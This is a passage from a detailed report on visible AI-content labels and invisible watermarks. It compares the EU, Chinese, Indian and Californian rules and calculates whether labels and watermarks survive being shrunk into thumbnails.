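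The deployer has the duty to label the image, but often a platform or search engine makes the thumbnail, and neither is a deployer if it only passes content on. The guidelines partly address this problem. Where content goes through a complicated chain of production and distribution, deployers should take proportionate measures to ensure that the label is clear to the foreseeable audience at first exposure. The suggested measures include contracts with distributors and settings for how the interface displays the picture.

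How far this goes probably depends on who controls the small copy. The holiday company decides how the gallery on its own website looks, so it has little excuse for an unreadable label there. It doesn't control a social network's feed, but it knows the feed will shrink any picture it uploads, so it could print a larger label or use the network's labelling tool. If a stranger copies the picture to a blog and a search engine makes a thumbnail from the blog, the company can do almost nothing, and it would be odd to hold it responsible.

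This is an inference, because the guidelines never discuss thumbnails. The scrolling example is hard to reconcile with the objection that a thumbnail is only a link and that exposure begins when the page opens. That objection also overlooks the many pictures people see in feeds but never tap. Viewers didn't have to play the video to be misled by the YouTube thumbnail of Alex Pretti's altered portrait.

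### The lighter rule for art and satire

Deep fakes in evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works need only a less intrusive disclosure that doesn't spoil the display or enjoyment of the work. "Evidently" means that the nature of the work must be obvious to the people who see it. To judge this, the Commission looks at the work's style, where it appears and what the audience expects there. A picture that both informs and entertains counts as informative, so the ordinary rule applies.

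Under the final guidelines, an advertisement might count as evidently creative or fictional in certain situations, and so qualify for the lighter rule. PPC Land reports that the rule doesn't extend to advertisements, but it relies on a law firm's analysis of the draft guidelines. The festival picture wouldn't qualify on any reading, because it is meant to make people believe that the town looks like that.

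For works that qualify, the label keeps the same "AI" design but can go in more places. On a website, it can appear next to the image. A film can carry it in the opening or closing credits, and a gallery can print it on a leaflet or entrance ticket. Viewers must still receive it by the time they are first exposed to the work, without having to look for it.

This freedom creates a problem for thumbnails. Suppose a humour site publishes a realistic fake photograph of a minister asleep in parliament, with an "AI" label just below the frame. Visitors to the site can see the label and tell that the picture is a joke. An image search shows the thumbnail without the label or the surroundings that made the satire evident, even though the site met the rule where it published the picture. A label inside the image would help, but the lighter rule allows satirists to leave it out.

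### China's 5% rule

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect on 1 September 2025. They require providers to add an explicit label, meaning one that users can clearly perceive, when their services fall under an earlier rule on content that might confuse the public. The accompanying standard lists text-to-image generation as a typical case. If a service lets users download or export an image, the file must also contain the visible label.

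Under Article 9, a user can ask for an image with no visible label. The provider may agree once the user agreement sets out the user's responsibility for labelling, and it must then keep records of the recipient for at least six months. An advertising agency can therefore legally obtain an image without a visible label, but it becomes responsible for the labelling.

Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025) explains that anyone who posts AI-generated content must declare it and apply the platform's label. Platforms must check uploads for the provider's metadata, the user's declaration or other traces of AI, and then place a notice around the content that describes it as confirmed, possible or suspected AI output. Article 10 of the measures forbids maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding labels. Automatically cropping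 every picture the same way to make thumbnails is presumably not malicious, so this ban would not easily cover it.

The exact form of the label is in a national standard, GB 45438-2025. It is mandatory, and Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* describes such standards as having almost the authority of law. For images, the Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025) requires:

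- text, which must include "人工智能" (artificial intelligence) or "AI", together with "生成" (generated), "合成" (synthesised) or both;
- a position at an edge or corner of the picture;
- a clear, distinguishable typeface;
- a text height of at least 5% of the picture's shortest side.

The reported 5% figure is therefore correct, and it applies to the height of the text. The shortest side of the Roman harbour picture is its width, 1,024 pixels, so its label would need letters just over 51 pixels tall. The editor's 40-pixel label would be too small.

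Because the minimum is a proportion, the label shrinks with the picture and still complies. At 5% of the width, the text would be 12.5 pixels tall in the 250-pixel copy, 4 in the gallery thumbnail and 3 in the search list. Text on a landscape picture of the same width could be even smaller, because the minimum depends on the shortest side, which is then the height. If the harbour view were 1,536 pixels wide and 1,024 tall, the 250-pixel copy would be about 167 pixels tall and its text about 8. A rule for thumbnails would have to set a minimum text size on the screen, and only the website or app that displays the picture could reliably meet it.

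The standard also has a gap on colour. Labels on written text and in interfaces must have a clear typeface and a clear colour, but the clause on images mentions only the typeface. Pale letters on a pale sky would satisfy that clause, though they would hardly satisfy the general definition of a label as something users can clearly perceive.

A label can also be cropped out because of its position. The standard's example puts the text in the lower right corner, which Wikipedia's search page cuts off tall pictures.

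The standard has separate rules for interface labels. A service can display text continuously near the content, or at the top, bottom or background of the screen, with no minimum size. This suits thumbnails better than the in-image rule because a site can keep the text the same size while the picture shrinks.

A company that publishes in both markets can't rely on the EU's basic icon in China. China's rules accept the letters "AI" alone as a corner mark on written text, but a label on an image must also include the Chinese word for "generated" or "synthesised". A bilingual label could meet both requirements, though it would take up more of the picture.

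### India's abandoned 10% rule

In October 2025, India's IT ministry proposed an amendment to its information technology rules that would have required a visible label to cover at least 10% of the visual display's surface area. For audio, the disclosure would have had to run during the first 10% of the recording.

An Indian label covering 10% of the Roman harbour picture would have been about 154 pixels tall if it ran across the full width. The shortest Chinese wording, "AI生成" at the minimum height, would cover roughly 0.5% of the picture, so the Indian label would have been nearly twenty times larger. In the gallery thumbnail, the Indian band would be 12 pixels tall, three times the height of the Chinese text.

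However, the draft set a size for the label but not for its lettering, so a large plain box with tiny words would have complied. The label would also have covered a tenth of every picture the rule applied to, whether it was a fake news photograph or a wedding portrait with an AI-generated guest.

Technology companies objected that a fixed share was rigid and hard to apply across different formats, and the ministry dropped it. The final rules, in force since 20 February 2026, require a prominent label that people can easily notice and adequately perceive. Services that let people create or alter such content must add the label, along with permanent metadata or another technical record of origin where feasible, and must not let users remove either. Social networks with more than five million registered users in India must also ask uploaders to declare synthetic content, check the declarations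 by technical means and display a label.

India's rules apply to content that looks real and shows a person or event that people could mistake for genuine. They would cover the festival picture but may not cover an empty synthetic landscape.

The change replaced a minimum size that anybody could measure with a standard that depends on judgement. This is probably an improvement for full-size images, because a small, well-placed label can be easier to notice than a large faint one. The 10% minimum was crude, but it was better for thumbnails in one respect, because a label of that size would have remained hard to miss in most of them. The new wording could in principle require the same visibility, since a label nobody can make out is not "easily noticeable", but it doesn't specify whether a platform should judge this on the original or on the reduced copy.

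### California's offer of a label

California's AI Transparency Act has been in force since 2 August 2026. The legislature passed it as SB 942 in 2024 and amended it in 2025 with AB 853, which delayed the start from January to the same day as the EU's rules. It covers providers of generative AI systems that are publicly accessible in the state and have more than a million monthly users or visitors.

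Besides the hidden disclosure, these providers must offer users a visible one that identifies the content as AI-generated and is clear, conspicuous, suitable for the medium and understandable to a reasonable person. Users may decline it and publish the festival picture with no visible label without violating this Act, whereas the EU's Act would require the holiday company to add one.

The statute sets no size or position for the visible disclosure, but requires it to be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as is technically feasible. A word in the corner would have difficulty meeting that requirement, because anyone can crop it off in a few seconds. Read strictly, the requirement favours a label that overlaps the main subject, although few users would choose one.

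From 1 January 2027, AB 853 will require social networks, file-sharing services, large messaging platforms and search engines with more than two million monthly users to look for standard provenance metadata. Their interfaces must then show users when this information is available and let them inspect it. Including search engines matters because they show so many pictures as thumbnails. But the law requires access to information about a picture's origin, which a platform could arguably provide behind a menu without putting any words on the thumbnail.

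### The four sets of rules compared

| | Who is responsible for the visible label | What triggers it | Size rule | Placement rule | Thumbnails mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The deployer | A deep fake | No minimum, but people must be able to read and recognise it | On the picture, or in an overlay that appears to be on it; beside the frame is allowed for evident art or satire | No, but first exposure includes scrolling on social media |
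| China | The provider, then the user and platform when the picture goes online | AI-generated content that might confuse the public, including text-to-image output | In-image text at least 5% of the shortest side; no minimum for interface labels | Edge or corner of the picture; interface labels near the content or elsewhere on the screen | No |
| India | The service that creates or alters the content, and large social networks | Realistic synthetic content showing a person or event | No minimum since the ministry dropped the 10% proposal | Prominent and easy to notice in the visual display | No |
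| California | A large provider must offer it, and the user decides | An image that the provider's system creates or alters | No minimum, but conspicuous | None | No |

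## Whether an in-image label can be read in a thumbnail

China's 5% minimum and India's abandoned 10% draft both set a label's size as a share of the picture, so its size in any thumbnail can be calculated and compared with the smallest letters people can read.

### How a label shrinks

Suppose the holiday company's festival picture is 6,000 pixels wide and 4,000 tall, the 3:2 shape that many cameras produce. The company labels it in letters 200 pixels tall, which is 5% of the shortest side. A thumbnail 250 pixels wide is 24 times smaller in each direction, so its letters are 8.3 pixels tall.

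In general, if the original's shortest side is S pixels and the text takes up a fraction p of it, the text is pS pixels tall. Shrinking the picture until its shortest side is s multiplies every length by s/S, so the height of the text in the thumbnail is

h = pS × s/S = ps

If the company exports the picture at twice the resolution, the label looks sharper at full size but is exactly as tall in the thumbnail. The label gets taller there only if it takes up a larger share of the picture's height or the thumbnail itself is larger.

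Text that is 5% of an image's height is about 8 pixels tall in a 250-by-167 thumbnail, 4 in a 120-by-80 gallery thumbnail and 2 in a 60-by-40 search thumbnail. Small captions on websites are often in 12- or 13-pixel type, whose capitals are roughly 9 pixels tall. Capitals of that height would take up 11% of the gallery thumbnail's height. At that size in Arial, "AI-generated" would span about 60% of the thumbnail's width, or nearly 80% in all capitals, while "AI" would span only 10%.

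A strip covering 10% of the image is harder to read than its size suggests, because most of it is blank background. It spans the full width of the gallery thumbnail but is only 8 pixels tall, so with a one-pixel margin above and below, the capitals can be at most 6 pixels tall. A compact box of the same area around the letters "AI" would allow capitals about 19 pixels tall.

### How many pixels a letter needs

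People recognise a letter mainly from its coarse structure, between one and three alternations of light and dark across its height. Recording one alternation takes at least two pixels, so in theory a letter six pixels tall can be read.

Ohnishi and Oda (2020), in *Unresolvable Pixels Contribute to Character Legibility*, tested how the number of pixels in a letter affects its legibility. They made versions of the lower-case letters a, c, e, o and s that were between 6 and 48 pixels high, displayed them all at the same size, and measured the lowest contrast at which 17 people could name them. Participants needed the most contrast at 6 pixels, less at 8 and less again at 12. Beyond 12, extra pixels made no significant difference.

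So a 6-pixel letter is readable if it stands out well from its background. This should apply fairly well to thumbnails, because the researchers shrank their letters by averaging, much as thumbnail software does. Participants had only five letters to choose from, which made the task easier than ordinary reading, but all five are round and easy to confuse, whereas "A" and "I" look much less alike.

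Those six pixels are the height of a lower-case letter. In Arial, a lower-case "e" is about 72% as tall as a capital, so the capitals in "AI-generated" must be just over 8 pixels tall for the lower-case letters to reach 6. *Introduction of a digital near-vision reading test for normal and low vision* assumes a similar minimum of 5 pixels for lower-case letters displayed without smoothing.

Chinese characters pack more strokes into the same space. In *Effect of Pixel's Spatial Characteristics on Recognition of Isolated Pixelized Chinese Character* (2015), Yang, Liu and colleagues asked 40 native speakers to name common characters built from coarse grids. With square pixels, the speakers named 28% correctly on a 6-by-6 grid, 70% at 8 by 8, 92% at 10 by 10 and 98% at 12 by 12. The researchers concluded that 10 by 10 was the minimum grid size.

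The test simulated the vision of someone with a retinal implant, so each pixel was either fully on or fully off. A thumbnail has shades of grey, which preserve more of a character's shape. The two characters in "生成" (generated) are fairly simple, and a reader who has seen the label before can guess them. But the participants saw each character very large and against a plain background. A Chinese label at the legal minimum would have characters about 8 pixels tall in the 250-pixel thumbnail, which is borderline. In the gallery they would be about 4 pixels tall, which is smaller than anything Yang and colleagues tested.

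The table converts these results into the share of the shortest side that the text needs in each thumbnail.

| Text | Minimum height | 250 × 167 | 120 × 80 | 60 × 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI" in capitals, strong contrast | 6 pixels | 3.6% | 7.5% | 15% |
| "AI-generated", strong contrast | About 8 pixels for the capitals | 5% | 10% | 21% |
| Chinese characters | 10 pixels | 6% | 12.5% | 25% |
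| Latin capitals, at the point where more pixels stop helping | 12 pixels | 7% | 15% | 30% |

Nine pixels is therefore too strict a minimum for "AI" alone, about right for "AI-generated", and slightly too small for Chinese. It is closer to a comfortable reading size than to the smallest readable one. *Human Centred Design Considerations for Connected Health Devices for the Older Adult* describes an experiment in which Darroch and colleagues tested type from 2 to 16 points on a small screen. Performance hardly changed above 6 points, but older users were most comfortable with 8 to 12 points. At the web's standard conversion rate, capitals are about 6 pixels tall in 6-point type and roughly 8 to 12 pixels tall in the comfortable range.

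### Size on the eye and sharper screens

A letter can have enough pixels and still be too small to see. Vision researchers measure a letter's size by the angle it spans at the eye, in arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree), because the same letter looks smaller from further away.

*CSS Values and Units Module Level 3*, the W3C standard for lengths on the web, defines a pixel by its apparent size at arm's length, about 0.0213 degrees or 1.28 arcminutes. By that definition, the capitals in a 5% label are 10.7 arcminutes tall in the 250-pixel thumbnail and 5.1 in the gallery. The lower-case letters are about 7.7 arcminutes tall in the thumbnail and 3.7 in the gallery.

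Studies disagree about how small text can be and still be readable. *Visual requirement for Chinese reading with normal vision* (Wang, Lin and Guo, 2019) tested 30 Chinese graduate students. The smallest size they could make out averaged 7.1 arcminutes for Chinese characters and 6.1 for lower-case English letters. To read at full speed, they needed 24.2 arcminutes for Chinese and 20.7 for English.

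Legge, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of newly designed fonts for visual accessibility*, found much smaller sizes were enough for 21 young native English speakers. The smallest lower-case letters they could read were just under 3 arcminutes (converted from the paper's units), and they reached full reading speed at around 5. The difference in tasks probably explains much of this gap. Legge and colleagues used sentences of simple words, which help a reader guess an unclear letter, and their participants had better than standard eyesight. The Chinese students were reading English as a second language, and the speed test flashed up the words one at a time.

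Reading a label falls somewhere between the two tasks, because a label has no sentence around it but labels use the same few words again and again. By either measure, most people with good eyesight could make out the English label in the 250-pixel thumbnail if they looked straight at it, though Wang and colleagues' figures suggest they would have to read more slowly than usual.

On an ordinary screen, the gallery thumbnail's resolution limits legibility before the size of the letters does. Legge and colleagues' participants could have read sharp print at 3.7 arcminutes, but the thumbnail's lower-case letters are only 3 pixels tall, too few to preserve their shapes.

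A high-density screen partly removes that obstacle. It fits four or more physical dots into the area of each web pixel, so if the site sends a copy with twice the width and height, the same small letters are almost 6 pixels tall instead of 3. People with very sharp eyes might then barely be able to read the label. The students in Wang and colleagues' study probably couldn't, because the letters are still only 3.7 arcminutes tall.

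Moving closer to the screen makes the letters look larger, and people often do this with phones. *How to design font size for older adults* recommends that researchers record viewing distance because a height in pixels or points doesn't fix the apparent size. But moving closer, like zooming the browser, only enlarges the thumbnail's existing pixels and can't restore letter shapes that the server discarded.

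### Contrast, blur and compression

Shrinking also makes letters fainter. In regular Arial, a stroke is about an eighth as wide as a capital is tall, so in a capital 4 pixels tall, the stroke is half a pixel wide. The software has to blend the stroke and the background into a single pixel.

A white label on a mid-grey sky might have a contrast ratio of 4.5 to 1, the level set by the accessibility guidelines mentioned earlier. If each stroke covers half a pixel in the thumbnail and the software averages the stored colour values, the contrast drops to about 2.4 to 1. With white letters on a solid black panel, the same blending reduces the contrast from 21 to 1 to about 5 to 1. A plain dark panel behind the text is therefore worth the little space it takes, especially as Ohnishi and Oda found that letters with few pixels need more contrast.

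The half-transparent versions of the EU icons are riskier. White letters on a half-transparent black panel over a white sky have a contrast of just under 4 to 1, even at full size.

Blending also closes the gaps that distinguish one letter from another, so an "e" can look like an "o". *Decoding network-mediated retinal response to electrical stimulation* models the vision that retinal implants could provide, and includes a test with a C-shaped ring whose gap is a fifth of its height. When the ring was less than 4 pixels tall, the gap turned grey and the model identified it less accurately. Above 5 pixels, accuracy was fairly stable.

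Chinese text can lose less contrast before it becomes unreadable. *Legibility Assessment of Visual Word Form Symbols for Visual Tests* reports that people could identify the standard shapes used in eye tests at under 3% contrast, but needed significantly more to identify even structurally simple Chinese characters.

Bold type keeps more of its contrast because its strokes cover more of each pixel, but it also narrows the gaps inside letters. Legge and colleagues tested only one typeface in two weights, and found that the bold version was no better for reading small print. Across their five fonts, the smallest readable size varied by only about 10% for people with normal vision. Making the label 50% larger would help more than searching for a better typeface.

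JPEG compression further damages a label that has already been shrunk. It works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, so a whole letter in a thumbnail can fall within one block. The letter's thin strokes are fine detail, which JPEG rounds most heavily. JPEG files also commonly store colour at half the resolution of brightness, so red letters on a blue background can smear in a thumbnail where black and white letters stay fairly crisp.

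### What a square crop removes

The formula is for thumbnails that show the whole picture, but many galleries and feeds crop pictures to squares. Cropping a 3:2 landscape photograph to a centred square of the same height removes one sixth of the original width from each side.

The crop removes a small "AI" in either corner, but it can leave part of a longer label. If "AI-generated" is in Arial at 5% of the image's height, the crop leaves "AI-ge" when the label is close to the right-hand edge and the misleading "rated" when it is close to the left-hand edge.

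A label that survives cropping is slightly easier to read than it would be in an uncropped thumbnail. If a gallery fits the whole festival picture into a box of 120 by 120 pixels, the picture is 80 pixels tall, and text at 5% of its height is 4 pixels tall. If the gallery crops the picture to fill the box, the picture is 120 pixels tall and the text is 6. Cropping to a square therefore helps labels near the middle of a landscape picture but removes those in the corners.

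Labels are harder to place on tall pictures because sites crop them differently. With a 2:3 picture, a centred square keeps the middle two thirds of the height, while the top-aligned square in Wikipedia's search results keeps the top two thirds. Only the band between one sixth and two thirds of the way down appears in both crops, and in a portrait that band usually contains the face.

### Five label designs compared

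| Design | Legibility in a 120-by-80 thumbnail | How much it obstructs | Ease of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner text | Poor for a phrase, unless the capitals take up about 10% of the height | Little | Very easy to crop off |
| Central mark | Good if it is large, and it survives most crops | Severely | Harder, because an editor has to rebuild the subject behind it |
| Border | Visible as a colour, but too thin for words | Not at all if it is outside the picture | Very easy to trim |
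| Repeated pattern | No better than one copy of the same size | Moderately to severely | Laborious by hand, because it covers the whole picture |
| "AI" icon | The best for the area it covers | Little | Easy in a corner, harder near the middle |

Repeating a label across an image protects it from cropping but doesn't keep it legible when the image is shrunk. Twenty copies of "AI-generated" at 5% become illegible grey smudges in the gallery. A viewer may notice that something covers the picture, but could easily mistake it for a photo agency's watermark.

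A border has a similar weakness. One whose thickness is 3% of the picture's height is a little over 2 pixels thick in the gallery, which is visible but too thin to hold text. Viewers would have to know already that, say, a purple frame means AI. A centred square crop also removes the left and right sides of the frame, leaving two coloured lines that look like part of the page design.

None of these marks would stop a determined person. The AI object removal discussed earlier can remove a word as easily as a passer-by, although it may fill in the covered area incorrectly. A half-transparent black panel is easier to remove than an opaque one because it only halves the value of every pixel underneath. In an uncompressed copy, doubling those values restores the photograph almost exactly, except behind the letters. With an opaque panel, the software has to invent what was there.

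For landscape pictures, the best compromise is probably the letters "AI", a tenth of the picture's height, on an opaque panel at the centre of the top edge. The panel would cover about 2% of the picture, a fifth of the area specified in India's draft, and would survive a centred square crop. Its letters would be 8 pixels tall in the gallery thumbnail, but only 4 pixels tall and probably unreadable in the 60-pixel search thumbnail.

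A thumbnail of this size has little room for text explaining whether a model generated the whole festival scene or only upscaled a photograph.

### The Commission's user tests

The European Commission had its icons tested in several member states before publishing them. According to the annex by Bontcheva and colleagues, the tests compared designs on whether people noticed, recognised, understood and trusted them, and on how authentic the content seemed. All the designs scored well for noticeability, but those with a clear word such as "modified" did significantly better on both noticeability and clarity. Respondents said the explicit wording made the nature of the content less ambiguous.

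The annex gives no sample size, scores or display sizes, but says the methodology and findings will follow. The European Commission's *EU Icons for labelling AI-generated content* says that adding a text label improved performance "across all measures", but also gives no figures. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme that advised on the Code, had called user testing before deployment essential, so it is good that the tests took place. But without the display sizes, nobody can tell whether the results apply to thumbnails.

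A text label may be unreadable in a thumbnail, and longer wording becomes unreadable first. Smashing Magazine's *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling* (2026) calls pairing any icon with plain text "a safe bet", which is good advice at full size. In a gallery thumbnail, a label limited to a quarter of the width has only 30 pixels. "AI" could have capitals about 23 pixels tall in that space, but "AI GENERATED", which people understood better in the tests, would have capitals about 3 pixels tall on one line. Putting "GENERATED" on its own line would hardly help, because that word is most of the label's length.

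A useful follow-up would show people the same icons at 250, 120 and 60 pixels for a second or two, then ask whether they saw a label and what it said. Other research has mostly varied features other than size. *Labeling Synthetic Content* (2025), one of the larger experiments, assigned 911 people to ten label designs or an unlabelled control group. The designs differed in tone, colour and icon, position and amount of detail, but size was not among the variables.

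### Readable but unnoticed

People in a laboratory reading test know where to look and are trying to read, unlike someone scrolling through a gallery.

*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) recorded viewers' eye movements and electrical brain activity while they looked at faces, some labelled as AI-generated, some labelled as human-made, and some unlabelled. Labelled faces produced a stronger early brain response than unlabelled ones, and which label they had made no clear difference. This suggests that viewers responded to the presence of a label before, or apart from, what it said. In a thumbnail, people might therefore notice a small dark box but be unable to read the letters in it.

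The researchers found no evidence that viewers could reliably identify the AI-made faces without the label. Viewers saw each face for four seconds, and people spend less time than that on individual items in feeds and search results, according to the study. The researchers also concluded that a label's position partly determines where viewers direct their attention. A mark in the middle of a face might therefore be easier to notice, but it would detract somewhat from the picture.

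Size affects whether people notice a label as well as whether they can read it, but the minimum size for each may differ. The 6-pixel minimum comes from people who were staring at a single letter on a blank background. To be noticed in a busy grid of thumbnails, a label would presumably have to be larger or stand out more, but we can't tell from legibility research by how much.

### Colour blindness, low vision and screen readers

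For colour-blind viewers, a label has to differ from its background in brightness as well as hue. Red letters on green leaves may stand out to most people but be almost invisible to someone who confuses the two colours. The Code's accessibility measures mention users with colour vision deficiencies. Black and white letters are the safest choice, and they also survive JPEG compression better. A border that conveys its message only through colour is the worst of the five designs for this group.

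People with low vision need much larger text. Legge and colleagues blurred their test sentences to simulate 20/90 eyesight, which means reading at 20 feet what someone with standard vision can read at 90. With this blur, the smallest readable lower-case letters measured 15 to 16 arcminutes. At arm's length, that means capitals about 17 pixels tall, or a fifth of the height of the gallery thumbnail. Reading at full speed would require capitals nearly half as tall as the thumbnail. Many people with low vision enlarge the page, but enlarging a thumbnail leaves its 4-pixel label blurred.

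Blind users depend on the image's alternative text, such as "AI-generated image of a harbour festival", which a screen reader can read aloud whatever the thumbnail's size. However, the alternative text normally belongs to the web page, not the image file. If another site copies the image, sighted visitors may still see the label in the image, but blind visitors will hear only what that site's editor has written, which may not mention AI.

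## Whether an invisible watermark survives downscaling

A thumbnail too small for a readable printed label may still carry an invisible watermark that software can detect. This depends mainly on how coarse the watermark's pattern is and how many pixels the thumbnail has.

### A simple correlation detector

Suppose the Roman harbour picture is square this time, 1,024 pixels on each side, in shades of grey from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The provider's software uses a secret key to generate a random pattern of +1s and −1s, one for each pixel. It then brightens every +1 pixel by a small amount, a, and darkens every −1 pixel by a. If a is 1, the change is too faint to see.

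To look for the mark, a program with the key regenerates the pattern. It subtracts the picture's average brightness from each pixel, multiplies the result by that pixel's +1 or −1, and averages the products. The mark adds *a* to every product, because +1 × +1 and −1 × −1 both equal +1. The picture's own light and dark areas fall on +1s and −1s about equally often, so they nearly cancel out.

They don't cancel out completely, and what is left over could pass for a weak mark. If the picture's brightness typically varies by s around its average, and there are N pixels, the leftover is typically about s/√N. The detection score compares the mark with this leftover:

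z = a ÷ (s/√N) = a√N/s

Let s be 25.6, a value that suits a fairly low-contrast picture and keeps the numbers round. The picture has 1,048,576 pixels, and the square root of that is 1,024, so z = 1 × 1,024/25.6 = 40. An unmarked picture would usually score between −2 and 2.

The detector also needs a threshold. A higher one produces fewer false positives (unmarked pictures reported as marked) but misses more weak marks. *Beyond Bit Matching* (Nurlanov, Weißberg and Bernard, 2026) describes a correlation detector in which a neural network reduces the picture to 1,024 numbers and compares them with a secret set. A perfect match scores 1, and a threshold of about 0.148 gives one false positive in a million. This threshold corresponds to a z of about 4.7, so a z of 40 leaves no reasonable doubt that a picture is marked.

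### Shrinking 1,024 pixels to 128

A 128-by-128 thumbnail has 16,384 pixels, one sixty-fourth as many as the 1,024-by-1,024 original. If the software shrinks the picture by simple averaging, each thumbnail pixel is the average of an eight-by-eight block of original pixels.

The thumbnail also can't hold patterns as fine as the original's. A row of 1,024 pixels can show at most 512 alternations of light and dark, while a row of 128 can show at most 64, so only the lowest eighth of the original frequency range remains on each axis.

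A coarse mark copes with this fairly well. If its pattern consists of eight-by-eight squares, each all +1 or all −1 and lined up with the blocks, averaging leaves its strength at 1. Its score in the thumbnail is

z = 1 × 128/25.6 = 5

A pattern that changes from pixel to pixel also loses strength. Each thumbnail pixel now averages 64 random +1s and −1s, which typically leave a surplus of about eight on one side. Eight out of 64 is one eighth, so the mark's strength falls to 0.125 and its score is

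z = 0.125 × 128/25.6 ≈ 0.6

According to the formula, both marks scored 40 in the original. In the thumbnail, the coarse mark is just detectable, but the fine one can't be distinguished from the interference.

Actual scores for thumbnails with the coarse mark vary around 5 by about 1 in either direction, so the detector would find roughly 60% of them with the one-in-a-million threshold. A threshold of about 3.1 would raise this to 97%, but the detector would then wrongly flag one in 1,000 unmarked thumbnails, or about a million if a search engine checked a billion. Even at this lower threshold, it would find fewer than 1% of the thumbnails with the fine mark.

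These figures assume that nobody has cropped or compressed the thumbnail and that the detector can line up its pattern with the thumbnail. They also assume that the thumbnail has as much contrast as the original, which is roughly true of photographs because their contrast comes mostly from large shapes. If the interference were all fine grain, averaging would reduce it too, and the scores could be up to eight times higher.

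The coarse mark's starting score of 40 is too high. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually alike, so a block of 64 doesn't provide 64 independent samples. The mark's true score at full size would be much closer to 5, so shrinking the image lowers the score less than the formula predicts. The thumbnail scores are unaffected.

Smaller thumbnails have even fewer samples. In a square copy 120 pixels wide, the best possible score for a mark of this strength is about 4.7. At 60 pixels wide it is 2.3, which is hard to distinguish from chance no matter how coarse the pattern is.

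Cropping causes a different problem, because the detector's pattern no longer lines up with the picture. Nurlanov and colleagues tested a classical correlation method on 512-by-512 images with a one-in-a-million false-positive rate. The method detected every mark in a group of 15 alterations that included JPEG compression and downscaling, but none in a group of 30 that included cropping, rotation and flipping. Their own trained system detected 98.5% of the marks in the second group.

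### Trained encoders and decoders

Most current systems replace the fixed pattern with a pair of neural networks. The encoder designs a mark to suit each picture, and the decoder reads it. Souček, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Seal*, describe Meta's version, which works as follows:

1. The software shrinks a copy of the picture to 256 by 256 pixels and gives it to the encoder, along with a message of 256 bits (zeros and ones).
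2. The encoder produces a faint pattern, also 256 by 256.
3. The software enlarges the pattern to the size of the original picture, weakens it in places where people would notice it, such as plain sky, and adds it to the picture.
4. To read the mark later, the software shrinks the copy it has to 256 by 256, and the decoder estimates each bit.

The two networks train together. The encoder marks a picture, the software crops, resizes or compresses it, and the decoder tries to recover the message. Each mistake leads to small adjustments in both networks. A third network learns to distinguish marked pictures from unmarked ones, which pushes the encoder towards marks that are harder to see.

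Souček and colleagues first let the encoder make strong, visible marks and then gradually reduced the marks' strength. When they started with faint marks, the decoder never did better than guessing. They also trained on larger pictures, with the same resizing steps that the system uses in practice. This raised the share of bits read correctly from 68% to 94% on images that had been cropped, compressed and changed in brightness.

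Trouble is likely in thumbnails narrower than roughly 256 pixels, the width of the grid. On a picture 1,280 pixels wide, the encoder's pattern is fairly coarse, with each element covering five by five pixels. Shrinking that picture to 256 pixels does much the same thing as the decoder's own software would do anyway. Below that size, the thumbnail loses parts of the pattern that the decoder expects. Wikipedia's 250-pixel article thumbnails are close to this limit, while its 120-pixel gallery and 60-pixel search thumbnails are well below it.

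### Marks added afterwards and marks built in

Pixel Seal adds its watermark to a finished picture, so it works with any image generator and with ordinary photographs. Google DeepMind's system also marks finished pictures, according to *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), although Cao and colleagues class its watermark as one added during generation. Google wanted a single system for all its current and future image models. By October 2025, Google had watermarked more than ten billion images and video frames.

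Other systems add the mark while generating the image. Many image models start with random noise and turn it into a picture step by step. *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 32 watermarking methods, describes one called Tree-Ring, which hides a pattern in the starting noise. Its detector has to work backwards from the picture to estimate that noise. Another approach retrains part of the image model so that everything it makes carries the same message. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports that a 48-bit message embedded this way usually kept more than 90% of its bits after various edits.

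Abud and colleagues found that built-in watermarks held up better when another AI model redrew the picture. Shrinking the picture still makes them harder to detect, because a small picture contains little evidence of a watermark.

The watermarking method *BitMark* (2025) shows the effect in an image model that works from coarse to fine. The average detection score rose from 0.2 at the coarsest stage to 4.0 at the fourth. The share of bits that followed the secret pattern rose only from 52% to 56%, so much of the improvement must have come from having more bits to count. These figures are for stages of generation rather than finished thumbnails, but the detector has the same shortage of samples in both.

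### Detecting a mark and reading its message

Some detectors report only whether a watermark is present, while others read a message, which might identify the model or the company that made the picture. Reading the message is harder because its bits have to share the available pixels.

If the provider divides the N pixels equally among k bits, each bit has N/k samples and scores z/√k, where z is the total score. With a total score of 40 and a 256-bit message, each bit scores 40/16 = 2.5, and the decoder gets it right about 99.4% of the time. In the thumbnail with a total score of 5, each bit scores about 0.3, and the decoder gets it right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

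At 62% bit accuracy, the message in a thumbnail is unreadable, but software given the expected message may still detect the watermark. The decoder gets about 159 of the 256 bits right, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 unmarked pictures would match 154 or more bits of the expected message.

Researchers often report bit accuracy, the share of bits the decoder reads correctly, but a decoder with high bit accuracy may still rarely recover the whole message. If it reads each of 256 bits with 99% accuracy, and the errors are independent, it gets every bit right only 8% of the time. In Abud and colleagues' tests, an older method called HiDDeN got at least one bit of its 30-bit message wrong more than 99% of the time. Providers can add redundant bits that let the software correct a few errors, but these also take up space.

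Losing the message could matter a good deal for AI-upscaled images, because a provider could use some of the bits to record whether its model generated the whole picture or only enlarged a photograph. If only the yes-or-no signal survives, software can detect that an AI system handled the picture but not what the system did to it.

### How small the tested images were

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a version of SynthID that Google offers to partners, with a 136-bit message on 10,000 photographs at 512 by 512 pixels, using 30 kinds of alteration. They set the detector to an average false-positive rate of 0.1% with the alterations at their harshest settings. The detector found 99.98% of the marked images when the strength of each alteration varied at random and 99.72% at the harshest settings. When several alterations were combined at their harshest, the detector still found 98.06%,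 but bit accuracy fell to about 89%, or about 14 wrong bits per message.

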